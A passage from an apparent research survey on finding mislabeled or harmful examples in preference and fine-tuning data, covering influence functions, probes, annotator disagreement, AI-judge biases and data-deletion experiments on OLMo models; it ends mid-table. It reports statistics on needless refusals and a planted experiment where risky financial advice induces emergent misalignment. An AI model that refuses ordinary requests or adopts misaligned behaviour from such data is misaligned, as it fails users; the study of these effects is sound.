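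To find the flipped labels, they measured each training pair's influence on the loss over a separate validation set of trusted pairs, and treated pairs that raised this loss as suspect. The validation set for length bias had 2,629 pairs whose chosen responses were short and helpful, and the one for sycophancy had 171 pairs whose chosen responses were helpful and objective.

Influence functions detected length bias more reliably than sycophancy bias, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.711 for telling flipped pairs from intact ones. Methods based on distance or nearest neighbors reached about 0.6, but they measured how far a training pair was from the validation pairs. That result is therefore weak evidence about audits like Song and colleagues', which look for conflicts between neighboring labels. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions also found more flipped labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3 percentage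 points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

Min and colleagues also ran the length test on the original labels and had people check the 100 most suspicious pairs. The annotators judged 47 of those labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 randomly chosen ones. This is good evidence that the method finds real errors, although it covers only the top of the ranking. The 13% error rate in the random sample is lower than the 25% that Yeh, Wang and colleagues found in their sample of HH-RLHF, which also included harmlessness pairs.

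The results depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but they had to represent the opposite of the suspected bias and come from similar data. With pairs from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUC fell to 0.62. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular bias wouldn't know which pairs to collect.

In a simulation with HelpSteer2, the researchers created an expert and a non-expert annotator who gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Using the same influence scores to adjust the non-expert's weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%, while adjustments based on distance or nearest neighbors lowered it.

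### Testing influence scores by retraining

A pair can have a high influence score even though deleting it changes little. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples for four models by their influence on abstention (declining to answer unanswerable questions). They then changed 2.5% of the data and retrained. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction.

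Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better than deleting the examples. Abstention rose when the new responses declined to answer and fell when they answered, and both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they didn't predict the effect of deletion.

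The researchers also compared influence with a probe for unanswerable questions. Both worked well for choosing which responses to rewrite when the goal was to discourage abstention. The probe was much less useful for encouraging abstention, probably because many of its top examples already taught the model to abstain.

Safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B showed a similar pattern. With the original data, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests on which higher is safer. Deleting the examples that supposedly weakened refusals left the score at 0.825. Rewriting the most helpful examples as refusals raised it only to 0.859, while rewriting them to comply lowered it to 0.416. Turning ordinary answers into refusals also worsened the score on XSTest, the test for needless refusals, from 0.516 to 0.252.

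Flipping a preference pair resembles rewriting, which may be why flipping worked better than deletion on OLMo 2. But deletion also worked well there, perhaps because Xiao and Aranguri removed a larger share of the data, leaving fewer similar examples from which the model could learn the same behavior.

### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What the auditor needs first | What the score shows |
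|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | A trained model and test outputs or trusted pairs | Estimated effect of slightly changing an example's weight |
| LESS | A short training run and target examples | Whether a training step on the example should help with the targets |
| Concept Influence | A trained model, test inputs and a direction for the behavior | Estimated effect of an example's weight on that direction |
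| Representation gradient tracing | A fine-tuned model and a bad output | Similarity to the request and to the change needed to produce the output |
| Projection difference | A direction and the model's own answer to every prompt | How much more of the behavior the training response shows |
| Probe | A direction | Resemblance to the behavior |
| Clustering | Vectors for the examples | Which examples resemble each other |

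Every method except clustering requires someone to name the behavior or supply an example of it. Clustering can reveal a behavior that nobody had thought of, but someone must then retrain the model without the examples to estimate their effect. Influence functions estimate this effect before retraining, but Luo and colleagues' results show that the estimate still needs to be checked by retraining.

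An auditor can cluster the pairs to find a suspicious behavior, build a probe for it to rank the whole dataset with little compute, and then retrain on edited data to measure the effect. Gradient-based attribution is worth the extra compute mainly when the behavior seems unrelated to the data that might have caused it, because probes are most likely to fail in those cases.

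## When annotators disagree: PRISM and PluriHarms

Clustering, probes and data attribution can all find a preference pair that goes against the rest of a dataset, but they can't show whether the annotator made a mistake or wanted something different. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) use annotators' reasons to tell the two apart. They count a label as an error if there is no valid reason for it, and a difference between two people's labels as human label variation if both have valid reasons.

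The researchers applied this distinction to the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained every label and then judged whether each explanation was valid. Automatic error detectors were much worse than people at telling errors from variation, and even GPT-4, the best system, did worse than people.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examines the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. Annotators favored different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers sorted the causes into four classes and ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause:

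| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
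| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row describes the disagreements most like mislabeled pairs, since some annotators may have missed an invented fact that others noticed. The paper's conclusion that most disagreements aren't mistakes depends partly on this list of causes, which has no category for annotators who misread the task or chose at random. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a careless choice can look like a preference for a shorter or longer response.

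A label also doesn't show whether the annotator disliked the rejected response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and to give reasons. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses, so a dataset that kept only one winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. On a question about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three raters accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

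The 79% figure is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The individual judgments are better evidence, because in 225 of 321 cases (70%), one person accepted more than one response to the same prompt. Two similar pairs can therefore have opposite labels even if both annotators would have accepted every response.

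Some disagreements reflect annotators' stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that one of the four annotators in the VariErr data chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which analyzes the same data, finds that certain annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other, a pattern that random mistakes wouldn't produce. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the variation in labels to how individuals react to particular items, so people in the same demographic group don't necessarily share these habits.

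### Responses without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question the assumption behind this debate that annotators have preferences to record. They draw on survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later work suggested that people often form a preference only when asked. For example, they choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

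Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories:

| Category | What produces the response | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Show the same item again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator judges by whatever stands out at the moment | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
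| Measurement artifact | The annotator is confused, inattentive or influenced by the layout | Change the order, and look for ratings that make no sense | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes | Check that the answer survives the other tests and fits related answers | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

Consistency tests can't detect an annotator who reliably applies the wrong standard. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may give stable answers to different questions. Discovering this difference requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

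### Repeated and reworded items

PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, some of whom happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same response differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

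The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the artifacts, an annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

These cases show that some ratings are unstable, but not how many, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps and didn't report how many repeats received similar scores. The categories also depend partly on assumptions about content. The researchers assumed that greetings couldn't support a real preference, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes.

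Their broader estimate for PRISM, that the typical annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, is weaker evidence because they matched prompts by text embeddings and didn't require the responses to match. Of 136 conflicts they examined more closely, only 65 involved the same response, and people can reasonably give different responses different scores.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline prompts to study where people disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset to test the effect of wording. It has no exact repeats, so they used text embeddings to find seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning and one prompt to be more harmful in each of the other four.

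On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. On the other four pairs, 7.9% rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points above the more harmful one. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of these choices are debatable. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, one prompt includes the words "without exploiting them" and the other asks for detailed steps. Without exact repeats of the same prompt, it's also hard to distinguish sensitivity to wording from careless rating.

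### Who a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues next looked at what happens to the overall verdicts if a developer keeps only consistent annotators. For each annotator and harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they computed

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

Each random set has as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across random prompts. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio and compared the halves.

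They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points. Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.19-point figure is the gap between the mean ratings of the two halves of the annotators, so if the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

To get verdicts, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict than panels drawn from everyone on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

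Filtering out inconsistent annotators would tend to remove the more permissive ones, since the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Age, race, education, income, politics and religion did little to predict inconsistency among the 97 annotators, although a sample of this size could miss small differences. A developer who checked only the demographics after filtering would therefore see little change, even though the remaining annotators were stricter.

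It's also doubtful that a high ratio means unstable preferences. Suppose half the prompts about weapons and half the prompts about money are dangerous, and the rest are harmless. An annotator who rates every weapons prompt 90 and every money prompt 10 has a ratio of 0. An annotator who rates every dangerous prompt 90 and every harmless one 10 has a ratio of about 1, the same as if the ratings were random. The filter would remove the second annotator, who judged each request on its merits. Some of the link with permissiveness could have the same cause, because someone who treats whole sensitive topics as dangerous gets a low ratio and a high average rating.

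Filters that look for disagreement with other annotators can also remove the wrong people. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets with known spammers. In one dataset, 19 of 123 annotators (15%) were spammers. The filters were most accurate when they removed only the lowest-ranked 2% to 4% of annotators. When they removed more than 5%, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers' answers resembled everyone else's, and the recognizable spammers tended to repeat the same answer. A filter can therefore keep a spammer who always gives the most common answer and remove genuine annotators who disagree with the others.

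*Users as Annotators* (2025) reports better DPO results after removing the least attentive fifth of users. But the users were simulated, and a single reward model supplied the attentive users' preferences, so there were no minority views for the filtering to remove.

### Ten annotators with two rules

Suppose ten annotators each label 100 of 1,000 similar pairs, where one response is short and the other is detailed. Seven annotators always choose the short response, and three always choose the detailed one. The dataset then has 700 labels for short responses and 300 for detailed ones.

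An auditor looks at each pair's 15 nearest neighbors and deletes the pair if most of them have the opposite label. If the labels are randomly mixed, most of the neighbors favor short responses for about 95% of pairs. The auditor therefore deletes about 285 of the 300 labels favoring detailed responses and 35 of the 700 favoring short ones. The chance that two random labels agree rises from 58% to 96%, so the dataset looks much cleaner. But every deleted label correctly recorded what the annotator wanted. Song and colleagues' protection for rare prompts wouldn't help, because these prompts are common and only the preference is unusual.

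Now suppose that all ten annotators prefer short responses but choose the wrong one 30% of the time. The label counts would be about the same, and deletion would now remove mostly mistakes. Additional records would distinguish the two cases:

| What the dataset records | Seven and three follow opposite rules | All ten share a rule but make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous label per pair | 70% favor short responses | 70% favor short responses |
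| Annotator identities | Seven people at 100%, three at 0% | Everyone near 70% |
| Repeated items | Each person always gives the same answer | Each person repeats an answer 58% of the time |
| Labels from all ten people | Every pair splits 7 to 3 | 27% of pairs split 7 to 3, and the rest vary |

Even with these records, an auditor would need the three annotators' explanations to tell whether they liked detail or had misunderstood an instruction to reward brevity.

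Most public preference datasets lack this information. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used ones don't have the repeated or reworded items their tests require. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally included only combined labels, and the individual labels came out later with *Diverging Preferences*. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two with both multiple labels and known spammers.

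Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with 20 or more other items between an item and its repeat.

If annotators' groups are known, a developer can estimate a separate correct label for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this while also estimating how often each annotator answers carelessly. It was tested on 150 simulated annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed more often, majority voting and four other standard methods increasingly missed the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, partly because the data were sparse. With five random annotators per item, about a third of items would have no minority label. NUTMEG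 also assumes that everyone in a group shares the same view, so it wouldn't help if the three annotators in the example belonged to different groups.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual cleaning rule. To train a reward model for a minority culture, it keeps only the pairs where a general reward model disagrees with the minority's label, which leaves a third to a half of the data. This concentrates training on distinctive preferences, but it also keeps any mistakes the general model would have caught.

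### Training on divided votes

If a dataset has several labels per pair, a developer can train on the split itself. A soft label c is the share of annotators who prefer response A, so a 7-to-3 vote gives c = 0.7. The loss is

L = −[c log σ(g) + (1 − c) log(1 − σ(g))]

where g is the score of A minus the score of B. The loss is lowest when σ(g) = c, which for this vote means a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With a majority label, c would be 1 and training would keep widening the gap. Label smoothing uses the same formula, but the developer chooses c instead of taking it from the votes.

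A gap of 0.85 can't show whether ten people have the same mild preference or seven feel strongly one way and three the other. Variance-aware reward models try to capture this by giving each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s:

P(A preferred) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A large s means people value the response very differently.

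Preference labels alone can't determine both numbers, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out. A gap of 0.74 with both standard deviations at 1 predicts a 70% preference for A. So does a gap of 7.4 with both at 10. The researchers add two labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold, τ₁ and τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the bell-curve values that correspond to the chances of clearing them, then

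s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so s is about 2 and r is about 1.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on the original RewardBench. A Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels, so keeping the disagreement didn't help by itself. The variance-aware model scored 73.2% without extra labels and 78% to 82% with extra labels from an outside reward model or an LLM judge. Some of that improvement may come from the information about quality in those labels. Because the labels didn't come from people, the estimated variance also may not reflect how much people disagree.

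*Diverging Preferences* instead uses people's judgments of whether a response was slightly or significantly better. Its variance-aware model predicted preferences on MultiPref with 66% accuracy, about the same as a Bradley–Terry model. It was better at identifying pairs that divided annotators, with an AUC of 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the size of the gap between the Bradley–Terry model's scores for the two responses. An AUC of 0.615 is still too low to determine whether a particular outlying label is a legitimate minority view.

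The developer also has to decide what the chatbot should do when people disagree. In the ten-annotator example, a chatbot that follows the average preference gives everyone short responses, including the three people who want detail. The chatbot could instead ask how much detail someone wants, or the developer could estimate a separate preference for each person, as Movva and colleagues did for paragraphs and lists.

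## Errors in preference labels written by AI judges

When an AI judge applies a developer's written principles, an auditor doesn't have to ask whose taste a label reflects. A label that contradicts a principle is an error, at least when the principle is clear enough to decide the case.

### How a principle becomes a label

Anthropic researchers introduced preference labeling by AI judges in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They used AI labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. For each comparison, they gave a language model a conversation, a principle and two responses marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ..."

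The model doesn't have to write out an answer. The researchers took the log-probabilities ℓ_A and ℓ_B that it assigned to the two options and turned them into a soft label, c:

c = e^(ℓ_A) / (e^(ℓ_A) + e^(ℓ_B))

For example, log-probabilities of −1.2 and −2.6 give a c of 0.80 in favor of A. The researchers produced 182,831 labels this way. Training on the soft labels worked much better than training on labels rounded to 0 or 1.

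In another version, the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered. This reasoning usually settled on one option, so the model's probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers got better results when they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps a confident mistake from training a strong preference into the reward model.

The researchers wrote 16 principles and picked one at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust. As a result, two similar pairs can have opposite labels because the AI judge applied different principles to them. An auditor can't tell such a conflict from an error without a record of which principle the judge used for each pair.

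### When the principles settle the label

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) separates the labels that principles settle from those they leave open. The researchers had GPT-4o compare pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF under 21 principles, one principle at a time. Each pair then falls into one of three cases:

| Case | What the principles favor | What an auditor can conclude |
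|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one favors a response, and none favors the other | The opposite label is an error |
| Conflict | Some favor one response and some the other | The label depends on which principle has priority |
| Indifference | None favors either response | Neither label is an error |

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, the human labels contradicted a consensus 28.9% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rate mostly measures how consistent it is with itself, since it also determined the consensus. The crowdworkers weren't working from these 21 principles, so the human rate isn't an error rate either.

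Judges can also interpret the same text differently, as Song and colleagues' arbitrators did. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI judges checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response omitted both. OpenAI's o3 found no false statements in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. The researchers attribute most disagreements to differences in interpretation rather than oversight. But they designed the scenarios to make two values conflict, so judges would probably disagree less often about responses to ordinary requests.

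### A labeler that records its grounds

An LLM judge usually leaves only a verdict and perhaps an explanation. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, split the judgment into smaller steps and store each one. Llama 3.3 70B first assigns the prompt a topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions. Five are about the prompt, such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and four are about the response, such as whether it refuses. Eight fixed rules then turn the answers into a verdict. Six of them fit in a small table:

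| Request | Verdict if the response refuses | Verdict if it gives useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, framed as study, history or fiction, without asking for a method or steps | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |

One of the other two rules counts vague answers as partial compliance, and the other covers refusals that tell people where to get help for self-harm. The verdicts, from best to worst, are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict is labeled as chosen. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

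In one pair, the user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by attorneys. One response gives them, and the other declines to analyze legal advertising. The record lists the topic as harmless, the first response as informative and the second as a refusal, so the first ranks higher. Someone who disagrees can identify which classification, rule or ranking should change.

Lyu and Rahmani used a logic solver to confirm that two rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same case. The solver can't check whether Llama answered the questions correctly, so they compared its answers about 200 prompts with the most common answer among six people. Llama said that 73 prompts asked for step-by-step instructions, but the people agreed on only 30 of them, and Llama didn't miss any that the people had identified. It failed to classify eight other prompts, all of them harmful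 requests about self-harm, because it replied with a refusal or a message of support.

These one-sided mistakes had little effect on the final labels. Lyu and Rahmani changed the answer about step-by-step instructions from yes to no in the 109 affected training pairs, and only two labels reversed, mainly because another answer already marked the request as asking for a method.

### The same responses under an LLM judge

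For comparison, Lyu and Rahmani used verdicts from the same Llama model acting as an ordinary judge, with the rules written out in its prompt. Both methods gave a label to 443 pairs. The labels agreed on 350 of them (79%) and were opposite on 93 (21%). The verdicts behind the labels differed much more:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Recorded rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | 357 | 124 |
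| Helpful compliance | Justified refusal | 0 | 295 |
| Justified refusal | Harmful compliance | 84 | 8 |
| Other combinations | | 2 | 16 |

In 295 of the 443 pairs (67%), the judge labeled one response a justified refusal and the other helpful compliance. This combination was the most common, but it contradicts the rules in the judge's prompt, because complying with a request dangerous enough to justify a refusal is harmful. Most of these contradictions probably didn't change the preference label, since helpful compliance outranks both kinds of refusal.

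A likely cause is that the judge saw one response at a time, and the response affected how it interpreted the prompt. An earlier version of the rule-based labeler had the same problem. Llama classified the prompt again with each response, and its answers about the prompt differed between the two responses in 291 of 481 pairs. In the final version, Llama classifies each prompt once, without seeing a response.

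Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on each set of labels, five times per set. They counted refusals by searching the start of each answer for stock phrases:

| Labels used in training | Refused, harmless prompts that look unsafe | Refused, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| LLM judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Rules, prompt classified with each response | 44.6% | 85.1% |
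| Rules, prompt classified once | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The final rule-based labels reduced needless refusals by 5.1 percentage points compared with the judge's labels, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. Most of the improvement seems to come from classifying the prompt once, since the earlier version used the same rules and was only one point better than the judge, but the two versions also gave Llama different instructions.

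A justified refusal won in 84 pairs under the rules but in only 11 under the judge, so most of the 93 reversals probably replaced a preference for refusing with one for complying. Surprisingly, the model trained on the judge's labels refused more harmless prompts. A model may learn to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones more clearly when labels reward refusal only for dangerous requests, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

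No human has checked either set of labels, and the rule-based labeler selected the pairs, so the experiment can't show that rules are better than judges in general. The recorded labels also depend on the model that classifies the prompts. With GLM-4.5-Air as the classifier, 46 of the 465 labels in the full training set reversed.

### Recovering principles from existing labels

Most datasets don't record the grounds for their labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover them by searching for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the labels. The method has five steps:

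1. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that could explain each label, such as choosing the more polite response.
2. K-means groups the proposed principles by their text embeddings.
3. The method keeps one random principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for a response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The method drops principles that are rarely relevant or don't help, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

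The clusters contain principles, not preference pairs, and the method doesn't use the activations of the model in training.

Findeis and colleagues used recovered principles to look for broad biases in preference labels. A preference for numbered lists matched the label in 73% of the relevant AlpacaEval pairs and 72% of those in PRISM. A preference for overly long responses was relevant to almost every pair in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, but matched the label only about 57% of the time.

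The recovered principles can't reconstruct most of an annotator's reasoning. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method on three datasets with six language models. On average, a model that applied the principles reproduced 64.5% of the labels on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's overall judgment matched a simple majority vote among the principles on only 73% of pairs. The list doesn't specify which principle takes priority in a conflict, so the model has to use its own preferences to decide.

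When different models applied the same principle, they favored the same response only about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for one model asked repeatedly. Clifford and colleagues rewrote the principles to make them less ambiguous, but this raised the share of reproduced labels by just one percentage point. Because the recovered principles leave more than a third of the labels unexplained, a mismatch between a label and those principles is weak evidence of an error. Several lists of principles may also fit the same labels equally well, and a good fit doesn't prove what the annotators were thinking.

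### Whether judges' errors form coherent groups

A search for outliers works best when errors are rare exceptions among similar pairs. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes the biases of LLM judges as predictable and structured, which suggests that their errors could form large groups instead. This depends on whether the cause of the error is part of the difference between the two responses.

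AI judges and people differ partly in how much they favor longer responses. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, LLM judges had a length bias of 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for people. The bias varies between judges. According to *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favor longer responses considerably more than people do, while two smaller models favor them slightly less.

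Suppose the longer response adds a false claim in each of 200 similar pairs, and the judge prefers the longer response in 180 of them. A search for labels that contradict their neighbors would flag the 20 correct labels, and flipping them would make all 200 labels wrong.

Something similar happens when judges compare answers about images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. These figures imply that the judges usually chose wrongly when the more informative answer was incorrect, so most labels in a group of such pairs would be wrong.

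Label-noise detection can miss errors of this kind too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed the labels of 400,000 scanned documents and found about 10.5% wrong, yet the best model's predictions match 98.8% of the test labels. If the test labels have the same error rate, the model reproduces nearly 90% of the wrong ones, so a search for labels that contradict its predictions would miss most of the errors. The low estimate for UltraFeedback could be too low for the same reason.

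AI judges can also show position bias, favoring a response because of where it appears in the pair. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, showing each pair in both orders. Depending on the judge, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favored the first position for every criterion, including safety, and in all five languages.

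A judge's position bias does not necessarily produce systematic errors in the dataset. A difference vector contains no information about which response came first. If the developer randomizes the order, the affected labels are effectively random, and the errors scatter among similar pairs. A nearest-neighbor search could find some of them, but asking the judge again with the responses swapped is a more direct test. Position errors would form a coherent group only if the order followed a pattern, such as one model's responses always coming first.

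The argument that outlier searches miss judges' errors therefore holds for length and similar biases, but not for position bias in general. Some evidence also suggests that naming what the labels reward can expose a consistent error. Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, so comparing the labels with each other would reveal nothing unusual. GPT-4o agreed with only 34% of the reversed labels on its own, but with 61% when it applied principles recovered from them. A person who read principles that favored worse answers would notice the problem.

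Real biases are harder to recognize because they sometimes lead to the correct label. For example, longer responses are often better, and people favor length too. An auditor who finds a group of examples whose labels favor longer responses still has to compare those labels with the written principle or with careful human judgments to learn how many are wrong.

None of these studies clustered constitutional preference pairs by a model's activations, so the evidence for this use of clustering is indirect. The closest case is the group of OLMo 2 pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request, but the rubric GPT-4o used there didn't cover harm.

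Lyu and Rahmani's data would allow a more direct test. An auditor could compute difference vectors for the 443 pairs and check whether the 93 pairs with disputed labels form their own clusters or are scattered among the rest. People would then have to judge the disputed pairs against the written rules.

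## Which behaviors survive when flagged data are removed: OLMo 3

Deleting or flipping preference pairs restored many of OLMo 2's lost refusals. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested on OLMo 3 7B whether the same approach works for other behaviors, such as a political lean or a habit of reassuring people in distress. For most behaviors, deleting the examples that seemed responsible worked no better than deleting examples at random.

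Their training data were demonstrations, not preference pairs. Each demonstration is a prompt with a single response for the model to imitate, with no rejected response or preference label. Developers normally train on demonstrations before DPO, and this stage can shape a model's values. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Gemini models trained only on demonstrations after pretraining scored much like the finished models on most safety-related tests.

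### Seven behaviors and four rankings

Rosser and Lee took about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample, from the Dolci demonstrations for OLMo 3's reasoning model. They started from a version of OLMo 3 that had completed mid-training, a stage after general pretraining that concentrates on math, code, instructions and reasoning. They then chose seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

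- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning toward politically liberal answers
- leaning toward the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to 100 test questions. The researchers ranked the training examples in four ways. Three were an LLM judge (Gemini 3 Flash), the gradient-based method EK-FAC and a probe for each behavior. The fourth adapted Xiao and Aranguri's approach to data without rejected responses:

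s(x) = v · [h_after(x) − h_before(x)]

Here h_before and h_after are the mean activations for example x before and after fine-tuning, and v is the average change in activations on the test questions, scaled to length 1. Both this method and the probe use activations from OLMo 3 models, not text embeddings.

### Deleting flagged examples and random ones

The researchers deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and compared it with a model trained after the same number of examples had been deleted at random. They repeated this with the top 25%. Only refusals fell by clearly more than they did with random deletion.

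Deleting 2,500 flagged examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, although only about 50 examples (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern." Filtering with the probe did seem to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the original on all the other behaviors too.

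Training on a single kind of data also produced most of the behaviors. A model trained only on coding problems still developed a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides. It used less bold type and validated feelings less than the model trained on the full sample, and its refusals didn't increase. When Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding data with the examples ranked in the top 25% for refusal, refusals did increase. This is good evidence that refusals depend on a particular part of the data.

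Most surprisingly, the share of answers with bold type didn't fall when the researchers removed every double asterisk, the markup for bold, from the fine-tuning data. A poor ranking can't explain this, because the data no longer contained any bold type to imitate.

### Finding a planted cause

To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, so the model also behaved badly on unrelated questions. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete before the researchers retrained the model:

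| Method | Financial examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random deletion | 3,019 | 13.94% |
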